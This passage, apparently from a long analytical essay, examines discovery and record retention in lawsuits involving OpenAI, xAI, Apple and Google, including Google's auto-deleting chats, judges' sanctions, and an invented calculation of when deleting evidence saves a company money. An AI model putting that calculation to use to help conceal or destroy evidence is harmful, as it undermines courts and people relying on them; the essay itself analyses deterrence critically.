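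Discovery in the same case has still reached well beyond the Apple contract. Ray made Craig Federighi, a senior Apple executive, a custodian, but not Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, because xAI had not explained what unique evidence Cook would have. He also ruled that documents on competition in the smartphone industry as a whole went far beyond the claims, 9to5Mac reports. But District Judge Mark Pittman refused to let xAI keep Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails out of discovery, according to 9to5Mac. Relevant emails can therefore be discoverable even if they were sent from another company's account.

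Apple settled in September 2026, while the claims against OpenAI continue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. More filings from copyright suits also became public that month, but those suits tend to concern training data. Only a suit aimed at frontier development would make a company's testing and release decisions the main subject of discovery.

### How well the exhibits show motive

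Brockman's journal is unusually candid for corporate evidence. Musk's side filed it under seal in October 2025, and it became public in January 2026, according to Index.vn. On November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

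Musk's lawyers quoted these lines in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responded with much longer extracts. According to the filing, Musk had insisted in September 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes of that call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something that is essentially philanthropic and is also a B-corp or C-corp, which are both for-profit forms. The filing quoted Musk's words but omitted that he was discussing a change he supported.

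A second passage is harder to interpret. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about a concealed plan. OpenAI presents it as the reason he and Sutskever refused to make the commitment. The conditional wording fits OpenAI's reading better. However, the same extract also hurts OpenAI, because it includes "the true answer is that we want him out" and a prediction that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him in the end.

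When OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the fraud claim without a trial, she found that Brockman's musings in his journal were open to several interpretations, some perhaps innocuous and one supporting fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI litigation. She had been similarly cautious about the founders' emails in 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that she called them "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that Musk was likely to win. The journal is good evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company and saw a problem of honesty. Whether he deceived Musk also depends on what he told Musk and what Musk already knew, which the journal can't establish by itself.

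Hindsight makes such entries harder to judge, because a passing thought can look like a plan once the money arrives. *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in 2017, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time jurors saw the question, he had testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In his deposition, Brockman conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and said that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

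The journal also shows that polite emails can be misleading. On New Year's Day 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that it was "an honor to work alongside you". Eight weeks earlier, he had written privately that he and his colleagues wanted Musk out. He may have meant both, but a historian who had only the email would miss the conflict. A text that Altman sent Musk in February 2023 needs equally careful reading. According to Fortune (2026), Altman wrote "You're my hero" in a message complaining about Musk's public attacks on OpenAI.

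Messages between colleagues about a third party are usually more reliable, because the writer has less reason to flatter anyone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told fellow executives that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. He also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". In the same emails, executives worried about losing out to Amazon's cloud business. This suggests that Microsoft supported OpenAI partly because of ordinary competition, a motive its public statements would probably not have stressed.

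In July 2018 Zilis emailed Musk a rumour that some staff at Google DeepMind were using Twitter direct messages because they feared its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was spying on their email and chat. Part of an inner group was also said to be meeting in a London coffee shop without phones. Zilis had heard this from Altman, who helped run a rival lab, and from an unnamed friend, so the exhibit proves only that she repeated the story. If the rumour was true, people at a leading AI lab were moving sensitive conversations off company systems long before the current lawsuits, and for reasons unrelated to courts.

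Live testimony can fill gaps that documents leave. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for preferring that AI not wipe out humans. But Musk has told this story many times and may now remember his own version better than the original exchange. He also had an interest in presenting himself as essential to OpenAI's existence.

Lawyers select from testimony just as they select from documents. Before the trial, both sides revised which deposition excerpts they wanted to use, including from Toner and McCauley, and the defendants raised hearsay objections, according to Qazinform's *Musk and Altman update evidence as OpenAI court battle intensifies*. Neither side had a duty to give a balanced account of how OpenAI made decisions. An opponent's selections can prompt a fuller disclosure, as when OpenAI published the longer journal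 extracts only after Musk quoted the short ones, but this is much less likely on subjects that neither side needs to argue about.

The journal is also a poor guide to what future lawsuits will reveal, because Brockman kept it out of personal habit and companies don't need their presidents to write down their private doubts.

Ordinary working documents would be more useful as evidence about a release decision. Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a remark Altman had made to her more than two years earlier. The safety board's agendas, its list of models for review and any messages about skipping a review could confirm or contradict her account, if OpenAI still has them. Musk needed to prove a broken promise about a charity, but a plaintiff whose claim depended on the safety review would have good grounds to demand these records.

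## Google's deleted chats and whether court sanctions deter deletion

A company is more likely to keep records such as a safety board's agendas if it expects a court to punish their deletion. The best test of this so far is the lawsuits against Google. For more than fourteen years Google automatically deleted most one-to-one employee chats after a day, and plaintiffs have since asked judges in five federal courts to penalise it. The cases concern app stores, search and advertising, but Google also builds frontier models. Any AI company that sets its messages to delete automatically runs the same legal risk.

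### Deletion by default

On September 16, 2008, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo asking them to "think twice before you write about hot topics". He also announced that Google's chat tool would be "off the record" by default. Both passages appear in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (2025), part of an online collection of court filings.

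According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), Google generally kept chats with "history on" for 30 days to 18 months. It kept chats with "history off" for 24 hours, and every one-to-one chat started with history off. Switching history on during a conversation saved only the messages that followed.

Google's litigation holds did not stop this timer. Google told employees under a hold to turn history on before discussing anything relevant to the case. An employee had to remember that the hold covered chats, check the setting, judge in advance whether the conversation would be relevant to the lawsuit, and notice if the other person turned history off again. If that happened, the employee had a day to copy the messages somewhere else. The department alleges that few, if any, of the 129 custodians in the government's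 search case ever changed the default by hand.

Google also trained people to use the timer. In one exercise, two employees have worked all night on a fictional product called the gStroller, and one has drafted an exasperated email to their team leader after a component crashed for the fourteenth time. The right answer was to chat "off the record" instead, because Google did not retain those chats as it did emails. An AI company that trained its testers this way could lose the messages in which they first report a problem.

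Employees understood that turning chat history off could keep their messages out of discovery. 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces an exchange in which someone asks to keep history on "for memory purposes" and a colleague refuses, explaining that "when history is on, it's discoverable". According to the plaintiffs in the ad tech case, an employee under a litigation hold suggested in January 2020 moving a discussion to a history-off thread and leaving out one colleague because he was also under a hold.

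Staff also shielded emails by copying in lawyers. Google told them to put a lawyer in the "to" field, mark the email as privileged and "ask the lawyer a question", according to instructions quoted by 404 Media. The Department of Justice (2022) called these "silent-attorney emails" when the lawyer never replied. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) recounts that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, admitted adding lawyers to messages when he wanted confidentiality, not legal advice. Google eventually downgraded its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents. A false claim of privilege does less lasting damage than deletion because the document still exists and a judge can order the company to produce it, though it may arrive too late for lawyers to question a witness about it.

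### Why Google changed the setting

The Justice Department argues that Google's duty to preserve chats began by May 2019. That month Google began withholding documents as privileged, saying it had compiled them in connection with a Justice Department investigation, so it could not credibly deny that it expected one. In November 2019 it assured the department in writing that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion". But it kept deleting history-off chats every day, throughout the investigation and for more than two years after the department sued.

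Another plaintiff's lawsuit pushed Google to change how it kept chats. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, had sued Google over its app store in August 2020, and a motion for sanctions followed in October 2022. At a hearing in January 2023, a witness testified that Google could have preserved all chats for every employee under a legal hold. Google gave the Justice Department its written chat policy the same month. On February 8, 2023, Google committed to keeping chat history on for employees under a hold. The department's own sanctions motion is dated two days later.

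Google later turned history on by default for all employees. When Walker testified at the Epic trial that November, Epic's lawyer suggested Google had done this because it "got caught". Walker replied that Google had acted "after we found that employees hadn't been following the directions we'd given", according to *Judge James Donato rejects Google’s assertion that chats should have been treated differently than email* (2023).

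Both explanations could be true, since the January hearing would have shown Google how its staff behaved. But the department says Google had never monitored whether employees followed the hold, and Google kept the timer running for almost four months after the first sanctions motion. Google had faced a general risk of sanctions since 2019 but changed nothing until a second motion was days away.

### Google's defence

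In a chat policy quoted by 404 Media, Google compares a message "not intended to be kept" to a phone call or a conversation in person. The comparison fails once the duty to preserve evidence begins, because a chat, unlike a phone call, creates an electronic record that exists for 24 hours before it is deleted.

The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) responds to several further arguments Google made in the search case. Google said that history-off chats were for short exchanges, that it had told employees to save the relevant ones, and that the rules require reasonable steps, not perfect ones. It said the timer was part of the product's design and so was not evidence of intent. It also argued that the plaintiffs had lost nothing important, since it had produced four million documents and they had questioned more than 50 of its witnesses,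 and that the government had known enough to object years earlier. The department replied that Google had disclosed its practice only in pieces, to different opponents in different cases, and had never told the department about the 24-hour default.

Google's best factual point was that the chats it did produce had mattered very little. Few were responsive to the plaintiffs' requests, and no one had cited any in an expert report, a deposition or a motion. The department said this was to be expected, because employees saved the dull chats and let the revealing ones expire. The surviving chats can't show whether the deleted ones mattered, because the people who wrote them chose which to save.

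A court order in the Epic litigation let outsiders see some of Google's other chats. In February 2023, Judge James Donato ordered Google to search its preserved chats and some deleted ones that temporarily remained in backup files. On March 17, Google gave the Justice Department nearly 20,000 chats. In one, a senior Android manager wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements, which were central to the search case, "all day" with history off, although she knew she was under several legal holds. Another employee wrote of turning history off "so that we can speak (more) freely".

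The department picked these examples from chats that Google had found partly by searching for phrases such as "history off", so the examples probably exaggerate how often staff said such things. But they are hard to reconcile with Google's claim that the messages were short and unimportant.

### Three judges

Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence. He rejected the argument that chats deserved different treatment from email, because Pichai's testimony showed that employees used them for business. He chose a fairly mild remedy. On December 11, 2023, the last day of the Epic trial, he told the jurors they had seen evidence that chats were deleted "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they "may infer" the missing messages were unfavourable to Google. The instruction takes up two sentences of the US District Court for the Northern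 District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), and the jurors were free to draw no inference.

The jury found for Epic. One juror told a reporter afterwards that the deleted chats had affected the decision, according to *Epic juror confirms Google's deleted chats were a factor in the verdict* (2023). Google might have lost anyway, because the same juror also considered Epic's chief executive more credible than Google's. On July 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the verdict and the permanent injunction against Google in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025).

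Judge Mehta, who decided the search case in Washington without a jury, imposed no sanction. He found Google liable in August 2024 on the evidence that survived, so presuming that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case would not "move the needle", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Herrold and Jacobs (2024) note that this part of his ruling fills only three pages. Mehta added that he was not condoning Google's conduct and that the company "may not be so lucky in the next one".

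Mehta's remarks on the evidence give more cause for concern than his decision on sanctions. The case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages that had featured in earlier monopoly trials. Mehta was not surprised, because Google had trained its staff "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". It had told them to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or sport. If an AI company gave its staff similar advice, a release memo might never use the word "unsafe", which would make it less damaging in court and harder to find with search terms.

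Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's ad tech case in Virginia, also sat without a jury. At a hearing in August 2024, she called Walker's memo an "incredible smoking gun" that showed an intent to hide relevant information. She warned Google that its record would affect how much she could believe it, particularly about its intentions.

In April 2025 she ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised two advertising markets. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) quotes her finding that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", though she declined to sanction it "at this juncture". Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she declined because the government had won without any sanction, which was much the same reason Mehta gave.

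However, Brinkema dismissed the government's claim about a third market, for advertiser ad networks. The plaintiffs had asked her to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google on market definition and monopoly power, among other issues. That inference might not have changed the outcome, but Google won on this claim and received no penalty for deleting the chats.

The presence of a jury probably explains the different outcomes better than the judges' opinions of Google's conduct, since all three disapproved of it. Donato had to decide what to tell the jurors before anyone knew who would win. Mehta and Brinkema had no jury, so they could weigh all the evidence themselves, reach a decision and then ask whether a sanction would change it. If a company has already lost, a sanction usually won't change the decision, and the deletion adds nothing to what the company owes. This matters for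 AI companies because people who sue over injuries usually ask for a jury.

### The next two courts

A case led by Texas should test that explanation. The states sued Google over its advertising business in December 2020 and filed the State of Texas' *Plaintiff States' Motion for Spoliation Sanctions* (2025) on January 6, 2025. Google argued that the motion came too late, according to Perlman's *Google Says Sanctions Bid In Texas Ad Tech Case Too Late* (2025). In June 2025 Judge Sean Jordan ruled that a jury would hear antitrust claims from a dozen states and deceptive-trade claims from 15, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). If the case goes to trial, Jordan will have to decide before the verdict what to tell jurors about the chats.

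Publishers and advertisers are suing Google in New York over the same business. In May 2025 they asked for permission to seek an adverse inference, quoting Donato, Mehta and Brinkema in support. They stressed that two of those judges had declined to draw an inference only because Google had already lost, as Edelman notes in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. Google again called the request late. It also said, according to MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025), that the advertisers could not show the loss of any relevant evidence, though deletion itself makes such a loss harder to prove.

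On October 27, 2025, Judge Kevin Castel ruled for the New York plaintiffs that Google had monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publishers' ad servers. He did not need the missing chats because he adopted Brinkema's findings. DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025) explains that he relied on issue preclusion, which stops a party from disputing again what an earlier court has decided.

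Bloomberg Government's *Google Ad Cases Show How Binding Government Judgments Shape MDLs* (2026) says that this has transformed the strategic position in the private suits. It makes losing to the government more expensive, which could deter deletion, but it also makes damaging messages more dangerous to keep, which could encourage it.

### When deletion pays

A hypothetical company faces a $1 billion lawsuit and holds damaging executive chats. All the figures here are invented. If the company keeps the chats, its chance of losing rises by 20 percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $200 million. If it deletes them, there is a 30 percent chance that the court finds out and imposes a sanction. We assume the sanction does the same $200 million of harm as the chats would have done, and that the dispute over deletion adds $10 million. The expected cost of deletion is then 0.3 × $210 million,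 or $63 million, so deleting the chats saves the company $137 million on average.

Deletion saves money on average unless the chance of a sanction, *p*, is above about 95 percent. Deleting and keeping have the same expected cost when *p* × $210 million = $200 million, which gives *p* = 200/210. To deter deletion of this kind, courts would have to catch and punish nearly every instance.

More generally, the break-even chance is the harm the chats would do, divided by the harm of the sanction plus the extra costs. Severity therefore makes a large difference:

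| Invented sanction | Rise in chance of losing | Cost if sanctioned | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference half as harmful as the chats | 10 points | $110 million | None: deletion always pays |
| Inference as harmful as the chats | 20 points | $210 million | 95% |
| Inference twice as harmful | 40 points | $410 million | 49% |
| Default judgment, when the company had a 40% chance of losing without the chats | 60 points | $610 million | 33% |

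In the first row, even certain punishment would not deter the company. That may be the realistic case when the deleted message was vivid, because jurors will probably remember "ship it, we'll fix the evals later" better than an instruction that they may assume the deleted messages were unfavorable. But jurors can also imagine worse things than the company wrote, so the inference could do more harm than the chats would have. The Epic juror's remark shows only that the inference had some effect.

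The last row suggests that courts could deter far more deletion by ordering harsher sanctions than by catching more companies. Donato found the intent that the federal rule requires for a default judgment, but he instead let the jury decide whether to infer that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google. A judge may have good reason for restraint, because a default judgment makes a company lose the whole case for mishandling evidence, even if it would have deserved to win.

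The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, and a better one would be hard to get from court statistics. A count of the motions that judges grant leaves out every deletion that no opponent discovered. The Justice Department first asked Google about its retention policies in October 2019, did not receive the chat policy until January 2023, and began to learn the full story only after the motion in the Epic litigation. If an opponent has a 50 percent chance of discovering a deletion and the judge then has a 60 percent chance of imposing a sanction, the company's risk of being sanctioned is 30 percent, but the rate among motions would be 60 percent. Google's own results, a sanction from one judge out of three, don't give a reliable estimate either, because all three judges were considering the same company and the same setting.

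The calculation also assumes that the company knows its chats are damaging. A timer deletes everything, including messages that would have helped the company defend itself. If half of the company's lawsuits would depend on harmful chats and half on helpful ones, deleting all of them could cost it as much as it saved. Google's staff avoided some of this loss by choosing which chats to move off the record. This is one reason a setting that employees control is more useful than a timer to a company with something to hide.

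A company may also face several lawsuits that depend on the same messages. With five independent cases and a 30 percent chance of a sanction in each, the chance of at least one sanction is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, but the deletion also protects the company in all five cases, so the break-even chance in each stays at 95 percent. The cases aren't independent, however, and this helps opponents. Once Epic had exposed the practice, every later plaintiff knew what to ask for.

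Deleting chats can hurt a company even if the court imposes no sanctions. As Brinkema's warning about credibility suggests, a judge who distrusts a company's witnesses can rule against it without drawing a formal inference. Individuals also face risks. Edelman reports in *Add Viacom to the List of Google Discovery Victims* that critics have asked the State Bar of California to investigate Walker over his advice. A general counsel who could lose a law licence may refuse to approve a policy that would save the company $137 million. But an executive whose job depends on a message staying hidden may delete it even when the company would be better off keeping it.

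Finally, the calculation leaves out Sanchirico's third option, which is never writing the message. Even a 95 percent chance of punishment for deletion would protect only the messages that people still write.

### Signs of a change in behaviour

In June 2025 Edelman concluded that Google's violations had brought "no real penalty to date". This fits the search and ad tech cases better than Epic's, where at least one juror held the deletions against the company. The government had argued to Brinkema that unless she held Google accountable, Google and other companies following the case would go on encouraging employees to evade discovery.

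Google's own employees provide the best evidence about what happens when deletion stops. The plaintiffs in the ad tech case charted a sharp rise in the chats Google produced after it suspended the deletion timer. For at least two trial witnesses, the volume of substantive chats was eight times higher. Some increase was inevitable because Google was now saving messages it used to delete, and the government naturally chose witnesses who suited its argument. But if those two had moved all their serious conversations to the telephone, there would have been few substantive chats to save. They evidently kept typing about their work, though a count of messages can't show whether they had become more guarded.

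It is harder to tell whether other companies changed their settings, because chat settings rarely become public until somebody sues. Federal agencies revised their standard preservation letters in 2024, so a company under investigation can no longer easily claim it didn't realise it had to preserve disappearing messages. Yet if OpenAI's allegations are right, xAI executives were still using disappearing messages for sensitive business after the Epic jury's verdict.

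## What AI companies write down, keep and delete

OpenAI made its allegations against xAI on February 2, 2026, in a motion in the lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. The main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April until July 25, 2025. He now works for OpenAI, which would benefit if the court believed him.

### Disappearing messages at xAI

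According to OpenAI's brief, the witness calls disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company". When the witness joined, John Hering, an xAI investor and close friend of Musk's, told him to use them. Senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, and the witness saw employees at every level using it too. After Musk's social network, X, built a messaging service called XChat, Musk began telling xAI's staff to use that instead. The witness says he and Musk discussed business only on these two apps, and that Musk set the messages to delete themselves within a week.

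Their messages covered xAI's strategy, finances and operations, and how well Grok performed against ChatGPT and other rivals. Executives would probably use the same comparison to decide whether a new model was ready, so the timer may have erased internal reasoning about releases as well as evidence about the iPhone. Emails may not replace much of what was erased, since the witness says xAI's staff used email much less than staff at any other company in his 25-year career.

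If a company's messages are set to delete after one week, it has few left to save when it decides to start keeping them. Musk publicly threatened Apple with "immediate legal action" on August 12, 2025. If xAI had switched off every timer that day, it could have kept messages sent since August 5, but the witness had left eleven days before that. Any messages he and Musk had exchanged on a one-week timer would already have been deleted, unless somebody had copied them.

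OpenAI therefore needs the court to find that the duty to preserve began earlier. It points to June 10, 2024, when Musk first attacked the Apple deal, but in the post it quotes from that day, Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies, not to sue. A better argument for OpenAI is that xAI was the plaintiff. A plaintiff has to plan a lawsuit, so xAI presumably started planning some time before it filed on August 25.

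Musk and xAI were also already suing OpenAI in California, in a case that included competition claims. The witness does not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents for it. This doesn't prove that xAI sent no litigation hold, but it would be unusual to leave a chief financial officer out of one.

Intent is harder to prove, because the short timers could also have been set for security. The witness says Musk preferred timers of a week or less "to ensure that communications were not preserved", but doesn't mention lawsuits in that phrase. OpenAI claims that xAI's employees "recognized the litigation sensitivity" of particular messages, but in the sentence it quotes from the declaration, the witness says only that more sensitive information disappeared sooner.

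The judge would have to infer the rest from the circumstances, including the more than 1,000 lawsuits that OpenAI says involved Musk or his companies in five years. People with that much experience of litigation can't easily claim they didn't know the rules.

### xAI's answer

In November 2025, OpenAI asked X and xAI to admit that their executives and employees, including Musk, had used disappearing messages since June 2024 to discuss matters relevant to the case. A party that receives such a request must admit the statement, deny it, or explain in detail why it can do neither. By OpenAI's account, the two companies first refused to answer because they considered the question irrelevant. On December 31 they denied the statement on the basis that they were not currently aware of any such messages.

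OpenAI's lawyers argued that counsel had not seen any disappearing messages because the messages had disappeared. They also relied on the rule that a party may plead ignorance only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry. In *VeroBlue Farms v. Wulf* (2021), a court in the same Texas district held that a party can't claim not to know something and then deny it for that reason. xAI could make that inquiry easily by asking Musk and his senior colleagues whether they used Signal for work. In its answer, as OpenAI describes it, xAI neither confirms nor contradicts the witness's account.

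OpenAI asked the court to treat the statement as admitted. It also asked for an order that the companies either stop using disappearing messages for business or preserve them in full. Finally, it wanted a neutral expert to investigate what they had destroyed. The court could decide on penalties after the investigation. The order would be more useful to historians than any penalty, because it would preserve future messages.

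Searches of press and legal reports found no ruling on the motion and no written opposition from xAI, though the court's docket may contain both. The dispute could still matter at trial because OpenAI remains a defendant after Apple's confidential settlement. The court has refused to let OpenAI see the settlement's terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

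### Musk's missing messages

When OpenAI filed its motion, X and xAI had produced a handful of corporate policies and no internal emails or messages. By late May, more than two months after the deadline for substantially completing document production, OpenAI counted only 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026).

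X replied that "Mr. Musk is not a plaintiff in this action" and that no one was refusing to cooperate. According to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026), X argued that OpenAI should subpoena Tesla and SpaceX if it wanted emails from them.

OpenAI's count doesn't prove deletion, because slow or narrow searches would also produce a low number. At a hearing on May 13, X and xAI told Magistrate Judge Hal Ray that they were still producing XChat and text messages, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Ray gave them until June 3 to finish. If they had XChat messages to produce, the timers had not deleted them all, although the remaining messages may date from after the companies began saving them.

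The outcome of the dispute over Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails depended on a federal rule that covers documents within a party's "possession, custody, or control". Ray reasoned that when an executive uses another account for company business, the company controls that account too. Judge Pittman had upheld Ray's order by June 3, according to *Musk's SpaceX, Tesla Emails Fair Game For Apple, OpenAI* (Koenig, 2026).

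One reason Pittman gave for searching those accounts was that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. But OpenAI's witness, who held that job for part of 2025, swore that he discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat. The passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* don't name the sender or date the emails. If OpenAI's witness sent them, the emails contradict his declaration on an important point. If someone who held the job before or after him did, they show only that another chief financial officer communicated with Musk differently.

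Courts had noticed gaps in Musk's messages before. In the 2022 dispute over his purchase of Twitter, a Delaware court concluded that his side's custodians had probably let Signal delete relevant messages, which were "irretrievably lost". One gap showed because somebody had written "Got it", which implied that Musk had sent a reply, but his side had not produced one. The judge wrote that one would expect some evidence of that reply. Finding a gap this way depends on at least one person keeping their half of the conversation, and a timer that clears both phones would have deleted the "Got it" as well.

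In Musk's California case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge held in July 2025 that Musk was responsible for producing his business emails from all the companies where he is a senior executive, according to *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). That September, the court said his lawyers had "not been transparent" about their document productions and that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with his text messages.

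None of these passages contains a finding that Musk deleted messages to hide them, but they do make the former finance chief's account more believable, because two courts had worried about Musk's missing messages before he gave it. The trial in California still made many of Musk's private messages public, including texts with Altman and Zuckerberg. Either of them could have kept a copy, so messages may survive even if an executive deletes everything on his own phone.

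### Is xAI typical?

The witness's declaration is decent evidence that an AI company can run on disappearing messages, but even if he is right about xAI, it is a poor guide to other AI companies. He believed its retention practices were "far outside the norm for a company of its size and prominence". xAI's owner, Musk, has also publicly urged people to use Signal since at least 2021, and few employees would ignore an owner's preference about how to reach him.

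OpenAI's staff evidently wrote a great deal on Slack, by email and by text, some of which the Musk trial made public. They may also have discussed work on X. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for direct messages that the two companies' employees sent there. OpenAI replied that it did not control those messages, because a California law bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media accounts.

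Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered production anyway, at least in part, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*. Her order and Ray's both make it harder for a company to argue that a work conversation can't be obtained in discovery because it took place on somebody else's system. The orders can't recover messages that an employee deleted before anyone asked for them, so moving a conversation to a personal account may still hide it, but only if the people in it also delete it.

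Google now keeps employee chats by default, after its 24-hour deletion timer came to light in the Epic case. The setting covers only Google's own chat tool, so it would not save a conversation between two researchers on Signal. None of these disputes concerns internal messages at Anthropic or Meta, so we can't infer from them how long either company keeps its staff's chats.

Outsiders could learn from a published retention policy when each kind of record is normally deleted, but they would also need to know which apps people use for difficult conversations, who can change the deletion timers, and what happens to those timers when a lawsuit is likely. xAI's retention policies were among the first things it handed over, and they did not settle whether its executives were using Signal.

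### Rules are easier to obtain than reasons

Ray's order of May 13 made Apple produce its internal AI policies but not the documents relating to them, a distinction that could matter to anyone trying to learn why a company made a decision. X and xAI had sought both, arguing that Apple praised ChatGPT's safety in public while restricting its own employees' use of such tools.

He gave two innocent explanations for the restrictions. Apple might have thought it wise to limit all AI tools at work, or it might have considered ChatGPT the safest chatbot available but still wanted a policy on its use. Both are plausible, and the documents he refused to order might have shown whether either was true. But X and xAI were suing over competition, so Apple's reasons for a workplace rule had little to do with their claims.

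Ray similarly narrowed X and xAI's request for documents about Apple's agreement with Google. They wanted to know how it came about, how it was negotiated and who else had competed for it. Ray found this too broad and limited them to documents about whether Apple might use a single AI provider exclusively. But he readily extended Apple's duty to hand over its weekly reports on the ChatGPT integration, through July 31.

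A weekly report is easy to identify, and the company has already written it for its own use. To find the reasons for a decision, lawyers may have to search years of messages in which nobody labelled them as reasons. Even a plaintiff suing over the release of a dangerous model would probably get the release checklist long before the messages in which employees argued about whether to ignore it.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

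AI companies also keep large numbers of product logs, which record what users typed and how the model answered. OpenAI has preserved tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. The news organisations and authors suing it for copyright infringement obtained a court order for 20 million of them.

The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. But in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

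The judges wanted the apparently irrelevant conversations included because of OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. One factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original work. Ordinary conversations could show people using ChatGPT instead of reading a newspaper, even when ChatGPT never reproduces an article. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order were enough to protect them.

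These logs can show a great deal about what ChatGPT does but almost nothing about why OpenAI released it, because they record conversations between users and the model, not discussions among the executives who chose the launch date. A log could contradict a public claim that a model refuses certain requests, but it couldn't show whether the executives who made the claim believed it.

Logs become evidence about a decision when someone at the company reads them before the decision is made. Suppose an engineer samples 10,000 conversations from a trial version, finds 40 in which the model gives dangerous instructions, and sends the figure to an executive two days before launch. The conversations prove a failure rate of 0.4 percent, but if the engineer's message is lost, they can't prove that the executive knew about it.

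In July 2026, the Times and other news organisations asked the court in New York to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs. They also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI has itself accused xAI, its opponent in a Texas case, of destroying evidence.

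The alleged deletion mainly concerns ChatGPT's output. The search tools could reveal more about internal reasoning, because a company that can search its training data can find out whose articles are in it. Having such tools doesn't prove that anyone used them before the company decided to train a model. A record of who ran which search and who received the results would be much better evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew.

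Even very large archives can be temporary. The law firm Duane Morris says in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that courts now want AI companies to "preserve broadly first, negotiate smartly later", but that companies can later persuade them to lift the duty to preserve with good data on cost and privacy. The firm also warns that traditional litigation holds miss disappearing and system-generated data, and advises companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one product or group of users. A company with such controls would find it hard to justify letting its own executives' messages expire.

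### When AI tools keep the minutes

Product logs come from customers, but a company's staff also leave records when they use AI at work. Software can transcribe meetings, assistants can store the requests people type, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, can log each action. These records could preserve what people used to say aloud or work out in their heads.

The table below shows what different records of the same launch might contain, using the earlier example of the invented research manager whose cyber tests won't be done by the 14th.

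| Invented record | What it could show | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an agent running the tests | It finished 60 of 80 tests, and someone stopped it on Tuesday at 4:10 pm | Why that person stopped it |
| Transcript of the launch meeting | The manager objected, and an executive mentioned a rival's launch date | What two executives had agreed beforehand |
| Executive's request to an assistant | "Explain the launch date to the board, but leave out the unfinished tests" | Whether the board asked about them anyway |
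| Users' conversations after launch | The model helped someone write malicious code | Whether anyone had expected it to |

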